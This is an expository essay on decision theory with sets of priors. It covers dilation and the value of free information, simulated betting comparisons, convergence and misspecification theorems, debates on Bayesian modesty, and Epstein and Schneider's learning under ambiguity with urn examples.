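For an agent with one prior, free information is never a bad thing in expectation. I. J. Good proved this in 1967. If the agent must choose from a fixed list of acts and can first observe the result E of an experiment at no cost, then

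max E_P[u(f)] ≤ Σ P(E) · max E_P[u(f) | E],

where each maximum is over the acts f and the sum is over the possible results. The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of choosing after the result. The act that is best now will still be available later, and the agent will replace it only with an act that is better given the result. (Sampling that costs something is a different problem.)

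Suppose an agent holds $40 and may exchange it for the ticket on A either before or after the toss. If the agent had only the dry prior, the ticket would be worth $50 before the toss. The agent could instead wait, keep the $40 after heads, when the ticket is worth $10, and take the ticket after tails, when it is worth $90. That plan is worth $65 on average. An agent with only the wet prior would do the opposite and also expect $65. Either agent would pay up to $15 to see the toss first.

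An agent with both priors can't rank the ticket against $40 after the toss. If it follows Bewley's inertia assumption, it will keep the $40 whatever the result. It can foresee this before the toss, so waiting is worth $40 to it. Exchanging now is worth $50 under both priors, so the agent prefers to exchange now and would pay almost $10 to avoid waiting for the toss. A maxmin agent would do the same, since the ticket's worst case after the toss is $10.

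Stewart and Nielsen report that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) called such a payment "negative tuition". Wasserman and Seidenfeld had already pointed out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994) that dilation conflicts with Good's result, which they also trace to Frank Ramsey.

How much the agent loses by waiting depends on what it does when it has no ranking.

| Plan | Value under the dry prior | Value under the wet prior |
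| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange before the toss | $50 | $50 |
| Wait, then keep the $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Wait, then choose at random | $45 | $45 |
| Wait, then exchange whatever the result | $50 | $50 |
| Wait, then exchange only after tails | $65 | $25 |
| Wait, then exchange only after heads | $25 | $65 |

The unanimity rule alone permits any of these choices after the toss. An agent that plans to exchange regardless of the result, and can rely on itself to do so, loses nothing by looking. The loss comes from combining a set of priors with a policy, such as inertia or maxmin, that makes the agent abandon its earlier plan.

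### Is this an objection to sets of priors?

The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows something wrong with imprecise probabilities. Suppose you have no idea whether some claim is true. Someone who does know writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. The coin lands with the claim facing up. You now know that the coin landed heads exactly if the claim is true. White thinks you should still give heads a probability of one half, because you have learned nothing about how a fair coin landed. But then the claim must also have a probability of one half, and since the toss gave you no evidence about the claim, it must have had that single probability all along rather than a range.

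James Joyce replied that the probability of heads should widen. He argued that the toss is relevant to heads because it ties heads to a claim the agent has hardly any evidence about. The rain ticket example supports him. After the coin lands heads, a ticket on A pays in the same circumstances as a ticket on rain, which the agent could never rank against $40. If the agent kept a probability of 0.5 for A and a range from 0.1 to 0.9 for rain, it would value the two tickets differently despite knowing that they pay out together. An agent that accepts the original range for rain therefore has to accept the dilation, so White's argument is better understood as an attack on that range.

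An agent that knows its range will be 0.1 to 0.9 after the toss doesn't adopt that range now, because each prior's probability for A depends on how the coin lands, even though the range doesn't. The dry prior gives A a probability of 0.1 after heads and 0.9 after tails, so the agent can't tell in advance under which prior the ticket will be worth more. It can only average over the two results, and the average is 0.5 under both priors.

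Refusing free information is harder to defend. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued in 2016 that Good's theorem does not extend to sets of priors under the plausible decision rules, and that we should prefer rules that merely permit an agent to avoid free evidence over rules that require the agent to avoid it. By this standard, the unanimity rule without inertia does better than maxmin or unanimity with inertia, because it allows the agent to look at the evidence and then exchange anyway.

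Stewart and Nielsen add that giving up sets of priors wouldn't by itself restore Good's principle. An agent whose single prior is only finitely additive can be certain that an experiment with infinitely many possible results will raise its probability for some event, and such an agent may also pay to avoid information. But this comparison gives only weak support to sets of priors, because countable additivity removes the problem for a single prior when the possible results form a countable list, while a set of countably additive priors can dilate after one coin toss.

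### What indecision costs over a finite record

Even without dilation, an agent may have to make many choices before its priors converge. *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2024) measures how much this hurts the agent by simulating players who bet on a coin of unknown bias, one with a single prior and the others with sets of priors. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed counts of the players' choices in the same betting problem.

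In each game the players see four tosses and may then bet on a fifth. The computer draws a price δ between 0 and 1. A bet on heads gains 1 − δ if the coin lands heads and loses δ if it lands tails. A bet on tails has the opposite payoffs, and a player who abstains gets 0. The players remember all earlier tosses. Each test had 1,000 games, and the researchers ran 1,000 tests for each of five coins, whose chances of heads were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. All players faced the same tosses and prices.

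The player with one prior started with the uniform prior, Beta(1,1), and maximised its expected payoff. The other players each had a set of priors ranging from Beta(1,99) to Beta(99,1), which corresponds to s = 100 in the imprecise Dirichlet model and gives initial probabilities of heads from 0.01 to 0.99. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.93, while the set gives a range from 0.2 to 0.984. At a price of 0.55, the player with one prior bets on heads. A player using the set and the unanimity rule can't rank betting on heads, betting on tails and abstaining. A maxmin player abstains. A player that uses the probability in its range closest to one half bets on tails.

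The players with sets had no ranking in about 77 of the 1,000 games, whatever the coin's bias. After n tosses the range is 98/(100 + n) wide, and if prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that is also the chance that the price falls inside it. These chances add up to about 77 over the whole test, including 35 in the first 100 games and 13 in the last 500. The table gives average numbers of choices for the coin with a 0.9 chance of heads. A player who knew this chance would bet on heads in about 900 games.

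| Player | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One uniform prior | 899 | 101 | 0 |
| Set, with weight ¾ on the best case and ¼ on the worst | 869 | 131 | 0 |
| Set, maxmin | 830 | 93 | 77 |
| Set, using the probability closest to ½ | 835 | 165 | 0 |

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis summarise the original simulations in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*. They report that players with sets of priors did not earn more than the player with one prior under any of the nine decision rules tested, though some rules matched it when the coin was not strongly biased. More surprisingly, the player with one prior also did best at avoiding net losses. Abstaining avoids a loss in a single game, but some losing bets are inevitable, and a player who has passed up early winnings has less to offset them. In the later simulations, players who chose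 at random when they could not rank their options suffered net losses far more often than any others.

With the 0.9 coin, a player who knew the bias would expect to win about 410 units over 1,000 games. If the frequency of heads stays at 0.9, a player who abstains whenever the price falls inside the range gives up about 7.7 of these units, or only 2 percent. But half of that loss comes in the first 20 games, when the player gives up nearly half of the 8.2 units available. Choosing at random instead of abstaining leads to the same loss on average, because the bets on heads and tails cancel out.

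Much also depends on the choice of s = 100. With s = 2, a player would lack a ranking in only about three games out of 1,000. A narrower set would lead to better decisions but would represent less of the player's initial ignorance, a trade-off that Radzvilas and colleagues call the ambiguity dilemma. They also note that the comparison favours a well-chosen single prior, and that players with badly biased single priors can do worse than players with sets.

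They suggest that even the uniform prior would do badly if players could bet on the overall frequency of heads, because an agent with that prior would be confident from the start that about half of the 5,000 tosses will land heads. This is mistaken, since a uniform prior over the coin's bias makes every number of heads from 0 to 5,000 equally likely. An agent certain that the coin was fair would have that confidence.

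Changing the updating rule hardly helped. Dempster–Shafer theory represents beliefs by upper and lower degrees of support and combines evidence with its own rule. After 24 heads in 25 tosses, it narrowed the range from 0.2–0.984 to 0.206–0.976, and the maxmin player with the 0.9 coin abstained in 76 games instead of 77. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, examine Alpha Cut, a rule that discards the priors that fit the evidence worst, and find that it has its own problems with representing ambiguity, avoiding sure losses and making good decisions. All the theories they compare have roughly equally attractive convergence results, so they use performance over short records to distinguish them.

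## What if the truth lies outside every model the agent considers?

The merging theorems guarantee convergence with probability 1, but that probability is the agent's own. If the data come from a process to which none of its priors gives any weight, the guarantee may not cover what actually happens. This situation, called misspecification, is common. In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) consider it typically unrealistic to assume that one of a statistician's models is exactly right.

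In 2002, Massimo Marinacci studied an agent who draws repeatedly, with replacement, from one urn, and whose priors spread their weight over a list of possible compositions. If every prior gives positive weight to the true composition, they all concentrate on it and the ambiguity disappears. Marinacci and Massari asked what happens when the true composition is not on the list.

### A best model instead of a true one

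One test for fading ambiguity is whether the largest gap between two priors' forecasts of the next observation goes to zero along a single sequence of observations. The test doesn't involve the true process, so it makes sense even if the agent never learns what that process is.

What matters is how well the models fit the record compared with each other. Marinacci and Massari call a model m a strong maximum likelihood model on a sequence if, for every rival m′, the ratio

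(probability of the record under m′) / (probability of the record under m)

converges to a finite number. If m is the only such model, all these ratios go to zero. Their first theorem is that ambiguity then fades, provided that the list of models is finite and the priors form a compact set in which each gives every model positive weight.

Because the set of priors is compact, there is a smallest weight w that any prior gives to any model. The initial odds on a rival against the best model are therefore at most 1/w. Updating multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, so at every date they are at most the ratio divided by w. As the ratio goes to zero, so does this bound, and the odds on the rival become negligible under every prior by a common date. If the set contained priors with arbitrarily small weights on the best model, no common date would exist.

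By the second theorem, ambiguity fades with probability 1 under the true process if one model has a smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, averaged over the observations, than every other model. For a single prior and independent observations, this goes back to Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. He proved that the updated distribution ends up confined to a set of one or more models, and that it need not settle down within this set. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the concentration result to much larger families of models.

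The first theorem covers some cases that the second does not. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent considers two models. In the first, the coin is always fair, and in the second, its chance of heads on toss m is 0.5 + 0.1/√m. Both models have an average divergence of zero in the limit, so neither is the unique minimiser. The likelihood ratio of the second model to the first still goes to zero, by Kakutani's theorem, so the agent settles on the first model.

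Several models can also tie for best, with likelihood ratios that converge to positive numbers. Such models must eventually give nearly the same probability to each observation that occurs, but they may give different probabilities to observations that never occur. In Marinacci and Massari's example, an agent draws from an urn with balls of three colours, a, b and c. One model gives the colours chances of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, and the other gives them 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8. Every draw is a. Both models give a the same chance, so the draws never change the weights a prior puts on them. A prior with weight 0.3 on the first model always gives b a probability of 0.2, and a prior with weight 0.7 always gives it 0.3. Their third theorem excludes this case by requiring that the true process give every colour a positive chance after every sequence of draws. Under that condition, ambiguity fades if at least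 one strong maximum likelihood model exists.

### One false model wins

In Marinacci and Massari's two-colour urn, one model gives white a chance of 1/3 and the other 2/3. The two priors put weights of 1/2 and 3/4 on the 2/3 model. A white draw and a red draw cancel out, so the draws affect each posterior only through the excess of white over red.

Suppose that the true chance of drawing white is 3/5. Both models are false, but the 2/3 model is closer, with a divergence of 0.010 per draw compared with 0.148 for the other model. After 60 white draws in 100, the excess is 20, and the odds on the 2/3 model are about a million to one under the first prior and three million to one under the second. The forecasts from the two priors for the next draw differ by about two parts in ten million.

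This agent's preferences about the next draw are now almost complete, but some of its rankings are mistaken. It prefers a bet on white to a lottery with a 0.65 chance of the same prize, although the lottery wins more often. More draws only make it more certain of this ranking.

The agent can be wrong about more than the proportions. If somebody secretly swaps the balls so that the draws repeat white, white, red forever, the frequency of white tends to 2/3 and ambiguity fades. But because both of the agent's models treat the draws as independent, it keeps giving white a chance of about 2/3 even when the next ball is certain to be red.

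### Two false models tie

If the true chance of white is 1/2, both models are equally far from the truth. The excess of white draws is then a random walk that is equally likely to go up or down at each step. The table shows the forecasts under the two priors for different values of the excess, and how the agent ranks a bet on white against a lottery with a 0.55 chance of the same prize.

| White minus red | Forecast, first prior | Forecast, second prior | Gap | Bet or 0.55 lottery |
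| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 0.343 | 0.362 | 0.018 | lottery |
| −2 | 0.400 | 0.476 | 0.076 | lottery |
| −1 | 0.444 | 0.533 | 0.089 | lottery |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.083 | no ranking |
| 1 | 0.556 | 0.619 | 0.063 | bet |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.641 | 0.041 | bet |
| 5 | 0.657 | 0.663 | 0.007 | bet |

With probability 1, the excess returns to zero infinitely often. Each time, the likelihood ratio returns to 1 and the forecasts return to their starting values of 1/2 and 7/12. An agent with the imprecise Dirichlet model could also lose and regain a ranking forever, but the disagreement between its priors shrinks towards zero. Here the disagreement keeps returning to its original size, so preferences never become approximately complete.

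But most of the time the two priors give nearly the same forecast. The excess typically grows like the square root of the number of draws, and a large excess in either direction leads both priors to put nearly all their weight on the same model. The chance that their forecasts differ by more than 0.01 is about 38 percent after 100 draws, 4 percent after 10,000 and 0.4 percent after a million. Someone who examined the agent's opinions at a single late date would therefore probably find almost no ambiguity. The excess still returns to zero about 79 times on average in the first 10,000 draws.

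During these long periods of agreement, the agent is usually sure of something false. Huggins and Miller prove that when two models fit equally well, the updated probability of the first is close to 1 with probability one half and close to 0 otherwise, rather than approaching 1/2 as one might have hoped. Both of the agent's priors, once updated, therefore usually put nearly all their probability on the same false model, and they switch models together. White has a chance of only 0.5, so the 0.55 lottery is always the better choice, yet the agent prefers the bet nearly half the time.

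Incompleteness can be more constant than this. If the draws alternate between white and red, starting with white, the excess alternates between 1 and 0, so the gap between the forecasts never falls below 0.063.

### How common are ties?

With finitely many models of independent draws, an exact tie requires a special true process. In the urn, a tie happens only if the true chance is 1/2, and with any other chance both priors converge on the same model. Marinacci and Massari conclude that persistent ambiguity should be the exception, but they hesitate to apply this to real problems, where nobody picks models and parameters at random. In their example, researchers have proposed several models for predicting stock returns, and no statistical test clearly favours one of them, so an investor with several priors over those models still faces ambiguity despite plenty of data.

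A near-tie can last almost as long as an exact one. If the chance of drawing white is 2/3, the chance that white draws outnumber red ones reaches 95 percent after about 20 draws, but if it is 0.51, this takes about 6,800. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) makes the more general point that an agent whose models are all wrong may take longer to settle on the best one than it would if that model were true, although in simple cases it eventually recovers. Huggins and Miller report contradictory results of this kind in the reconstruction of evolutionary trees, where small changes to the data or models can reverse a confident conclusion.

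One proposed remedy is called bagging. The statistician draws many artificial datasets from the real one, with replacement, updates on each separately, and averages the results. If the artificial datasets are much smaller than the real one, but not too small, the averaged probability of each of two tied models tends to 1/2, for any prior that gives both models some weight. In the urn example, suppose the record has 5,000 white and 5,000 red draws, and each artificial dataset has 1,000 draws. The averaged forecasts of the two priors then differ by about 0.007, compared with 0.083 under ordinary updating. Bagging can therefore remove ambiguity that Bayes' rule leaves in place. But an agent that uses it no longer conditions its priors on the evidence, so its preferences before and after an observation are no longer linked in the way Bewley's axioms require.

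### Why Blackwell and Dubins are not refuted

The two urn priors satisfy the Blackwell–Dubins condition of absolute continuity in both directions, because each gives positive weight to both models. Each therefore assigns probability 1 to their merging, but they don't merge when the true chance is 1/2.

Both priors assign probability 1 to the long-run frequency of white being either 1/3 or 2/3. They therefore assign probability 0 to the set of sequences in which it is 1/2, which has probability 1 under the true process. The theorem allows merging to fail on any set to which the priors assign probability 0, so it does not guarantee merging here.

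In the proof, merging followed from the convergence of φ_n, the likelihood ratio of one distribution to the other. For the urn, if z is the excess of white draws,

φ_n = (3 · 2^z + 1) / (2 · 2^z + 2),

which is close to 1.5 when white is far ahead, close to 0.5 when red is far ahead, and exactly 1 when they are level. Under either prior, the excess drifts off in one direction for good, so φ_n converges. Under the true process it swings between these values for ever. The total variation distance over the whole future returns to 1/4 each time the colours draw level, since the priors then disagree by that much about the urn's composition.

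The theorem doesn't guarantee that the priors merge when the true chance is 3/5 either, because both rule out a long-run frequency of 3/5. They still merge in that case, because the data favour one model. So an outsider can't tell from a condition on the priors whether an agent's ambiguity will fade, unless the outsider also knows that the priors don't rule out the truth.

### Certifying one's own success

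Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that these convergence theorems show only that Bayesian agents are certain their opinions will converge to the truth, not that the opinions will converge. John Earman developed the point in 1992. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, goes further and argues that the theorems are a liability because they make a kind of arrogance compulsory.

In the urn example, the agent could say that it should have listed more models. Belot's argument concerns problems where a longer list doesn't help. An agent sees an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. It succeeds if its probability for "periodic" eventually stays at or above one half when the sequence is periodic, and below one half when it is not. No finite record settles the question, so it seems reasonable for the agent to be open-minded, meaning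 that after any record, some continuation would bring the probability to one half or more and another would bring it below one half.

Any open-minded agent will keep changing its mind forever if it sees digits that make "periodic" look likely, then digits that make it look unlikely, and so on without end. Belot proves that such sequences are typical in a topological sense, which he explains with a game. Two players take turns extending a string of digits, and a set of sequences is negligible if the second player has a strategy that always keeps the final sequence out of it. The second player can always add digits that make the agent change its mind twice, so the set of sequences on which the agent succeeds is negligible. Yet every countably additive prior gives success probability 1. An agent that thinks it might fail in the long run is therefore incoherent by Bayesian standards, even though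 it can describe the sequences that would make it fail.

Cisewski and colleagues reply that the topological standard defeats itself. In the same game, the second player can add long blocks of ones and long blocks of zeros, so that the frequency of ones swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Sequences in which the frequency settles are therefore negligible too. If agents had to treat topologically typical sequences as likely, they would have to expect that the frequency of ones will never settle, which is not a modest belief. Cisewski and colleagues would instead ask rival agents to agree about which events have probability zero, so that evidence can bring them together. This is a sensible standard for resolving disputes between agents, and the two urn priors meet it, but it does not protect agents against a shared mistake.

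Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, rejects a different premise of Belot's argument, countable additivity. An agent whose probabilities are only finitely additive may coherently doubt that its opinions will converge to the truth. In the earlier example of a coin that somebody might swap, one agent is even certain that its probability for infinitely many heads will stay at one half, and so will never approach the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that finite additivity also permits something worse than doubt, because an agent's probability for a false hypothesis can approach 1. In the cases it describes, the agent can't tell becoming certain of a truth from becoming certain of a falsehood, so it doesn't seem right to call the agent modest.

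Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, defends another answer, using sets of priors. Each prior may assign probability 1 to its own success without the agent being certain that the set will succeed. The set succeeds only if there is a single date from which every prior gives the true hypothesis a probability above one half. In his example, each prior gives equal weight to a fair coin and to some distribution over all periodic sequences. If the sequence is all zeros, each prior eventually gives a probability above one half to its being periodic. But after any number of zeros, some prior in the set still gives the fair coin a higher probability, because it initially gave the all-zeros sequence so little weight.

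The difference between pairwise and uniform merging matters here too. If a set of countably additive priors merges uniformly, all its members approach the truth together with probability 1 under each of them, so the agent is as certain of success as an agent with one prior. Weatherson's agent can be modest only because its set does not shrink. He recognises that the example goes too far, since no evidence would make this agent confident that the sequence is periodic, and he also requires a rational agent to be able to respond to evidence. An agent therefore can't combine this form of modesty with certainty that its preferences will become complete.

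### Filling the gaps between models

The urn agent considered only two models. The philosopher Autzen notes that Bayesian philosophers usually advise against leaving possible models out of the prior. *When does ambiguity fade away?* (Massari and Newton, 2020) shows what an agent gains by following that advice.

One result covers a continuum of models that form a regular exponential family, such as the standard models of coin tosses, normally distributed measurements or counts. The priors must form a compact set, and each must have a continuous density that is positive throughout the parameter space. Under these conditions, ambiguity about the next observation fades on every sequence along which the maximum likelihood estimate, suitably parametrised, stays bounded. For a coin, this means every sequence in which the frequency of heads stays away from 0 and 1.

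The proof compares the likelihood of each parameter value with that of the best-fitting value. After n observations, the ratio is e^(−nD), where D is the divergence between the two values. As n grows, nearly all of each updated prior's probability therefore lies within roughly 1/√n of the best-fitting value. A continuous positive prior density is nearly flat over such a short interval, so its height cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the total. The updated distributions end up almost the same for every prior, even if the best-fitting value keeps moving.

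An agent could instead consider every Beta(α, β) prior over a coin's chance of heads, with α and β between 1 and 4. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss ranges from (k + 1)/(n + 5) to (k + 4)/(n + 5). The gap is 3/(n + 5), regardless of the number or order of heads. If heads and tails are equally frequent, like the red and white draws that kept the two-model agent undecided, the predictions from these priors all approach 1/2. After 10,000 tosses, they differ by at most about 0.0003. The tie between 1/3 and 2/3 no longer matters, because models near 1/2 fit the data better than either.

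Both assumptions about the priors matter. If α and β could be arbitrarily large, the set of priors would not be compact, and the range would not narrow, as before, because some priors would barely change with any given amount of data. If a prior gave no weight to some interval of biases, its posterior could continue to differ from the others when the data pointed to that interval.

Agreement still doesn't imply accuracy. A sequence could contain longer and longer runs of heads and of tails, timed so that the overall frequency of heads swings between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. The priors all follow this frequency and agree ever more closely, but in the middle of a run of a million heads they still give the next head a probability of about one half. Including a continuum of biases doesn't help, because all the models exclude this pattern.

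Massari and Newton conclude that if ambiguity about a portfolio's returns fades, the investor's problem becomes the classical one of balancing mean against variance. Ambiguous beliefs may then explain a speculative bubble, but something else must explain speculation that persists in the long run. These conclusions depend on the investor's models forming one suitable family. They need not apply to Marinacci and Massari's investor, who considers a few rival theories and no intermediate ones.

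### Learning while fearing that every model is wrong

After 10,000 draws, half of them white, a statistician would see that neither urn model can be right. Each predicts about 6,667 draws of one colour, give or take about 50. The urn agent can't draw that conclusion by prior-by-prior updating, because all its priors divide their weight between those two models. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that can. It has a single prior μ over a set of models, but fears that the truth is not among them. It values an action a at

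the average, over models q weighted by μ, of min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + R(p‖q)/λ },

where R(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. For each model, the agent considers other distributions p that would make the action turn out worse, with a penalty for those far from the model. The number λ measures its fear. When λ is close to zero, the penalty is so heavy that the agent simply maximises expected utility.

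The strength of the agent's fear, λ, depends on the record. Lanzani compares the likelihood of the record under the agent's best-fitting model with its likelihood under the best-fitting distribution in a much wider class. The benchmark agent divides the second likelihood by the first, takes the logarithm, and sets λ equal to the result divided by the number of observations and by a constant c. If one of the agent's models is true, λ tends to zero. In Marinacci and Massari's urn with a true chance of 1/2, the logarithm per draw tends to 0.059, so the fear would never go away.

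Lanzani illustrates the value of this fear with a coin whose chance of heads is 0.6. The agent's models put the chance at 0.9 or 0.4. It can bet on heads or tails, gaining 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong, or stay out and get 0. The 0.4 model fits better, so an expected utility maximiser ends up betting on tails for ever and loses an average of 0.2 per toss. For the benchmark agent, λ tends to 0.081/c. It prefers staying out to betting on tails if λ exceeds ln 1.5, or about 0.41, which happens when c is below 0.2. If the chance of heads were 0.4, its fear would vanish and it would bet on tails and profit. Lanzani proves that, when one model fits best whatever the agent does, a suitable c brings the agent's average payoff close to what it could guarantee itself, and close to the best possible if one of its models is true.

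If a misspecified agent's behaviour settles down, its final preferences depend on how harshly it judges its models. A lenient agent ends up maximising expected utility under its best-fitting models, while the benchmark agent keeps a moderate fear of misspecification. An agent that treats small failures of fit as severe ends up with maxmin preferences over every distribution that its models do not strictly rule out. Although it began with one prior, the evidence has led it to act as if it had an enormous set of them. Its preferences are still complete, because maxmin preferences always are. Under the unanimity rule, the same set would leave it unable to rank a bet on heads, as the set of all Beta priors did.

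The benchmark agent's behaviour may also never settle. In Lanzani's application to monetary policy, a central bank follows a cautious policy. Its models explain the results well, so it worries less that they are wrong and tries a more aggressive policy. The models fail to explain the new results, so the bank becomes more worried again and returns to the cautious policy.

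## Can ambiguity remain when an agent has learned all it can?

An agent can learn a coin's chance of heads from past tosses only if that chance stays the same. Suppose instead that each toss uses a different coin. The agent knows that the tosses are independent and that every coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but it knows of no link between the coins. Its set of priors then contains a distribution for every sequence of chances p_1, p_2, … within those limits.

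Under each of these distributions, the chance of heads on the next toss doesn't depend on the earlier tosses, so updating doesn't change it. The interval for the next toss stays at 0.4 to 0.6, whether the agent has seen ten tosses or ten million. A ticket that pays $100 on heads is worth between $40 and $60, as it was for the bent coin. More tosses can narrow that range for the bent coin but not here, so this agent will never rank the ticket against a known 0.5 chance of $100.

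Many pairs of these distributions violate the Blackwell–Dubins condition of absolute continuity. By Kakutani's theorem, two of them merge if the squared differences between their chances on each toss have a finite sum, and otherwise they stay at a distance of 1. But restoring absolute continuity wouldn't remove the ambiguity. If the agent admits only sequences in which the chance is 0.5 on all but finitely many tosses, the distributions are mutually absolutely continuous and every pair merges. The interval for the next toss is still 0.4 to 0.6, however many tosses the agent has seen, because the next one could be an exception.

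The agent is not certain that the frequency of heads will settle at all, but it is certain that the frequency will not settle outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. It is also nearly certain that the next 10,000 tosses will include at least 3,500 heads.

### Urns that change between draws

Most environments are less extreme, with some features that stay fixed and others that change. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, illustrate this with urns that each hold five balls, black or white. One of the five is a "coin ball", which is black if a fair coin landed heads and white if it landed tails. The agent doesn't see how the coin landed. The other four balls differ between three set-ups:

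- **Known urn.** Two of the four are black and two are white. The agent draws repeatedly from this urn, with replacement.
- **Fixed urn.** The agent again draws from a single urn, but knows only that the four include at least one ball of each colour.
- **Changing urns.** Every draw comes from a new urn. The coin ball has the same colour in all of them, but a new administrator, who knows nothing of earlier urns or draws, picks the other four, with at least one of each colour.

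The table gives the chance of black on the next draw for an agent that treats every permitted composition as possible and learns by Epstein and Schneider's rule.

| Record | Known urn | Fixed urn | Changing urns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No draws | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| One black draw | 0.52 | 0.33 to 0.71 | 0.31 to 0.73 |
| Very many draws, 60 percent black | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.80 |

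The fixed urn and the changing urns look alike at first. A black draw from the fixed urn is evidence about all five balls, but with changing urns it is evidence only about the coin ball, since the next administrator starts afresh. Epstein and Schneider find it intuitive to prefer the fixed urn for a bet on black once a black ball has been drawn. Their agent has this preference because it uses maxmin, which ranks bets by their worst case, and the lowest probability of black is 0.33 for the fixed urn and 0.31 for the changing urns.

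Maxmin preferences are complete, but an agent can instead apply the unanimity rule to the same intervals. Such an agent eventually ranks a bet on black from the fixed urn against an even chance of the same prize, but it never ranks a bet on black from the changing urns against that chance. The interval for the changing urns ends up as wide as it began, only 0.1 higher, so the agent gains some rankings and loses others. At first it can't rank the changing-urn bet against a 0.35 chance of the prize, but it comes to prefer the bet. It also starts out preferring a 0.75 chance to the bet, and later can't rank the two.

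### Several likelihoods for one parameter

Anyone who knew the composition of Marinacci and Massari's urn would know the chance of each colour, but with changing urns, someone who knew the colour of the coin ball would still not know the chance of black. If λ of the other four balls are black, that chance is (λ + 1)/5 with a black coin ball and λ/5 with a white one, and λ can be anything from 1 to 3. Epstein and Schneider therefore attach a set of likelihoods to each value of the parameter, here the colour of the coin ball. The parameter represents what stays fixed, and the set of likelihoods represents what changes in ways the agent doesn't try to learn. Walley's 1991 statistical model also had several likelihoods for each parameter value, but Marinacci's 2002 model of draws from a single urn had only one.

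A theory, in their sense, consists of a prior over the parameter and a likelihood for each past draw. After every draw, the agent updates each theory by Bayes' rule and keeps only those that satisfy

probability of the record under the theory ≥ α × highest probability of the record under any theory,

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. With α = 1, only the best-fitting theories survive. The agent repeats the test from scratch each time, so a theory that fails now may return later. To forecast the next draw, it combines every surviving opinion about the parameter with every likelihood in the set. It re-evaluates the past in hindsight but takes all the likelihoods equally seriously for the future.

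The test is needed because a longer record can widen the range of probabilities that the theories imply. If the agent keeps every theory, the probability that the coin ball is black ranges from 0.37 to 0.82 after three black draws in five, and from 0.26 to 0.95 after six in ten. The six black draws are strong evidence for a black coin ball if each urn has only one other black ball, but the four white draws are evidence for a white coin ball if each urn has three other black balls. As long as the frequency of black stays between about 29 and 71 percent, the range grows towards the full interval from 0 to 1.

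### What settles and what does not

Epstein and Schneider prove that the agent's opinion about the parameter settles if the parameter has finitely many possible values and four conditions hold. The long-run frequency of each outcome must exist. One parameter value, θ*, must fit those frequencies better than any other when the agent picks the most favourable likelihood for each outcome. At least one prior must give θ* a positive weight, and every prior that does so must give it at least some common minimum weight. The probability of θ* then gets close to one under every surviving theory by a common date. The forecasts for the next draw approach the set of likelihoods for θ*, which may contain many members.

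Under the most favourable account of the changing urns, there were three black balls among the four whenever the draw was black, and one whenever it was white. Each black draw is then 4/3 times as likely with a black coin ball as with a white one, and each white draw is 3/4 times as likely. After 60 black draws in 100, the odds are (4/3)^20, or about 315 to 1, in favour of a black coin ball. The agent will become certain that the coin ball is black if more than half of the draws are black in the long run.

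This certainty can be mistaken. If the coin ball is white and every administrator happens to choose three black balls, the chance of black is 3/5 each time, and the agent becomes certain that the coin ball is black. Its interval for the next draw is then 0.4 to 0.8, although the true chance would be 0.2 if the next administrator chose only one black ball. A black coin ball with two other black balls in every urn also gives a chance of 3/5, so the draws cannot distinguish the two explanations. The test rejects both, since each makes those 100 draws more than 10^14 times less probable than the account fitted draw by draw does. An agent that kept both would have an interval from 0.2 to 0.8, wider than before the first draw.

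Epstein and Schneider apply their model to an investor who learns how much more stocks earn than a safe asset. The investor thinks the average monthly return has a fixed part and a changing part that adds or subtracts up to 0.1 percent. After t months, the investor's range for the yearly premium over the safe asset extends about 129/√t + 1.2 percentage points either side of the estimate. More data shrinks only the first term. The investor is cautious and looks only one period ahead, so they buy stocks only if the whole range is above zero. If the estimate is 5 points, that takes about 96 years of data, compared with 55 without the changing part. If the estimate is 1 point, no amount of data is enough.

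### When the test discards too much

In *Learning under Ambiguity*, Heyen (2014) found an anomaly in the test that appears even when each parameter value has only one likelihood. Two urns each hold a white ball, a black ball and a third ball that is either white or black. The agent knows that a fair coin toss determined the third ball's colour in the risky urn, but knows nothing about what determined it in the ambiguous urn, so it admits every prior over the ambiguous urn's two possible compositions. It uses maxmin and sets α at 0.8. At first it values a $1 bet on black at 1/2 in the risky urn and 1/3 in the ambiguous one.

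Then the agent sees one black draw from each urn. The chance of black in the risky urn rises to 5/9. For the ambiguous urn, the best-fitting prior puts probability 1 on two black balls and gives the draw a probability of 2/3. The agent drops every prior that gave the draw less than 0.8 × 2/3, or about 0.53, including the one with equal weight on both compositions. The lowest chance of black under any remaining prior is now 7/12. Since 7/12 is more than 5/9, the agent prefers the ambiguous urn, although it has seen the same evidence about both.

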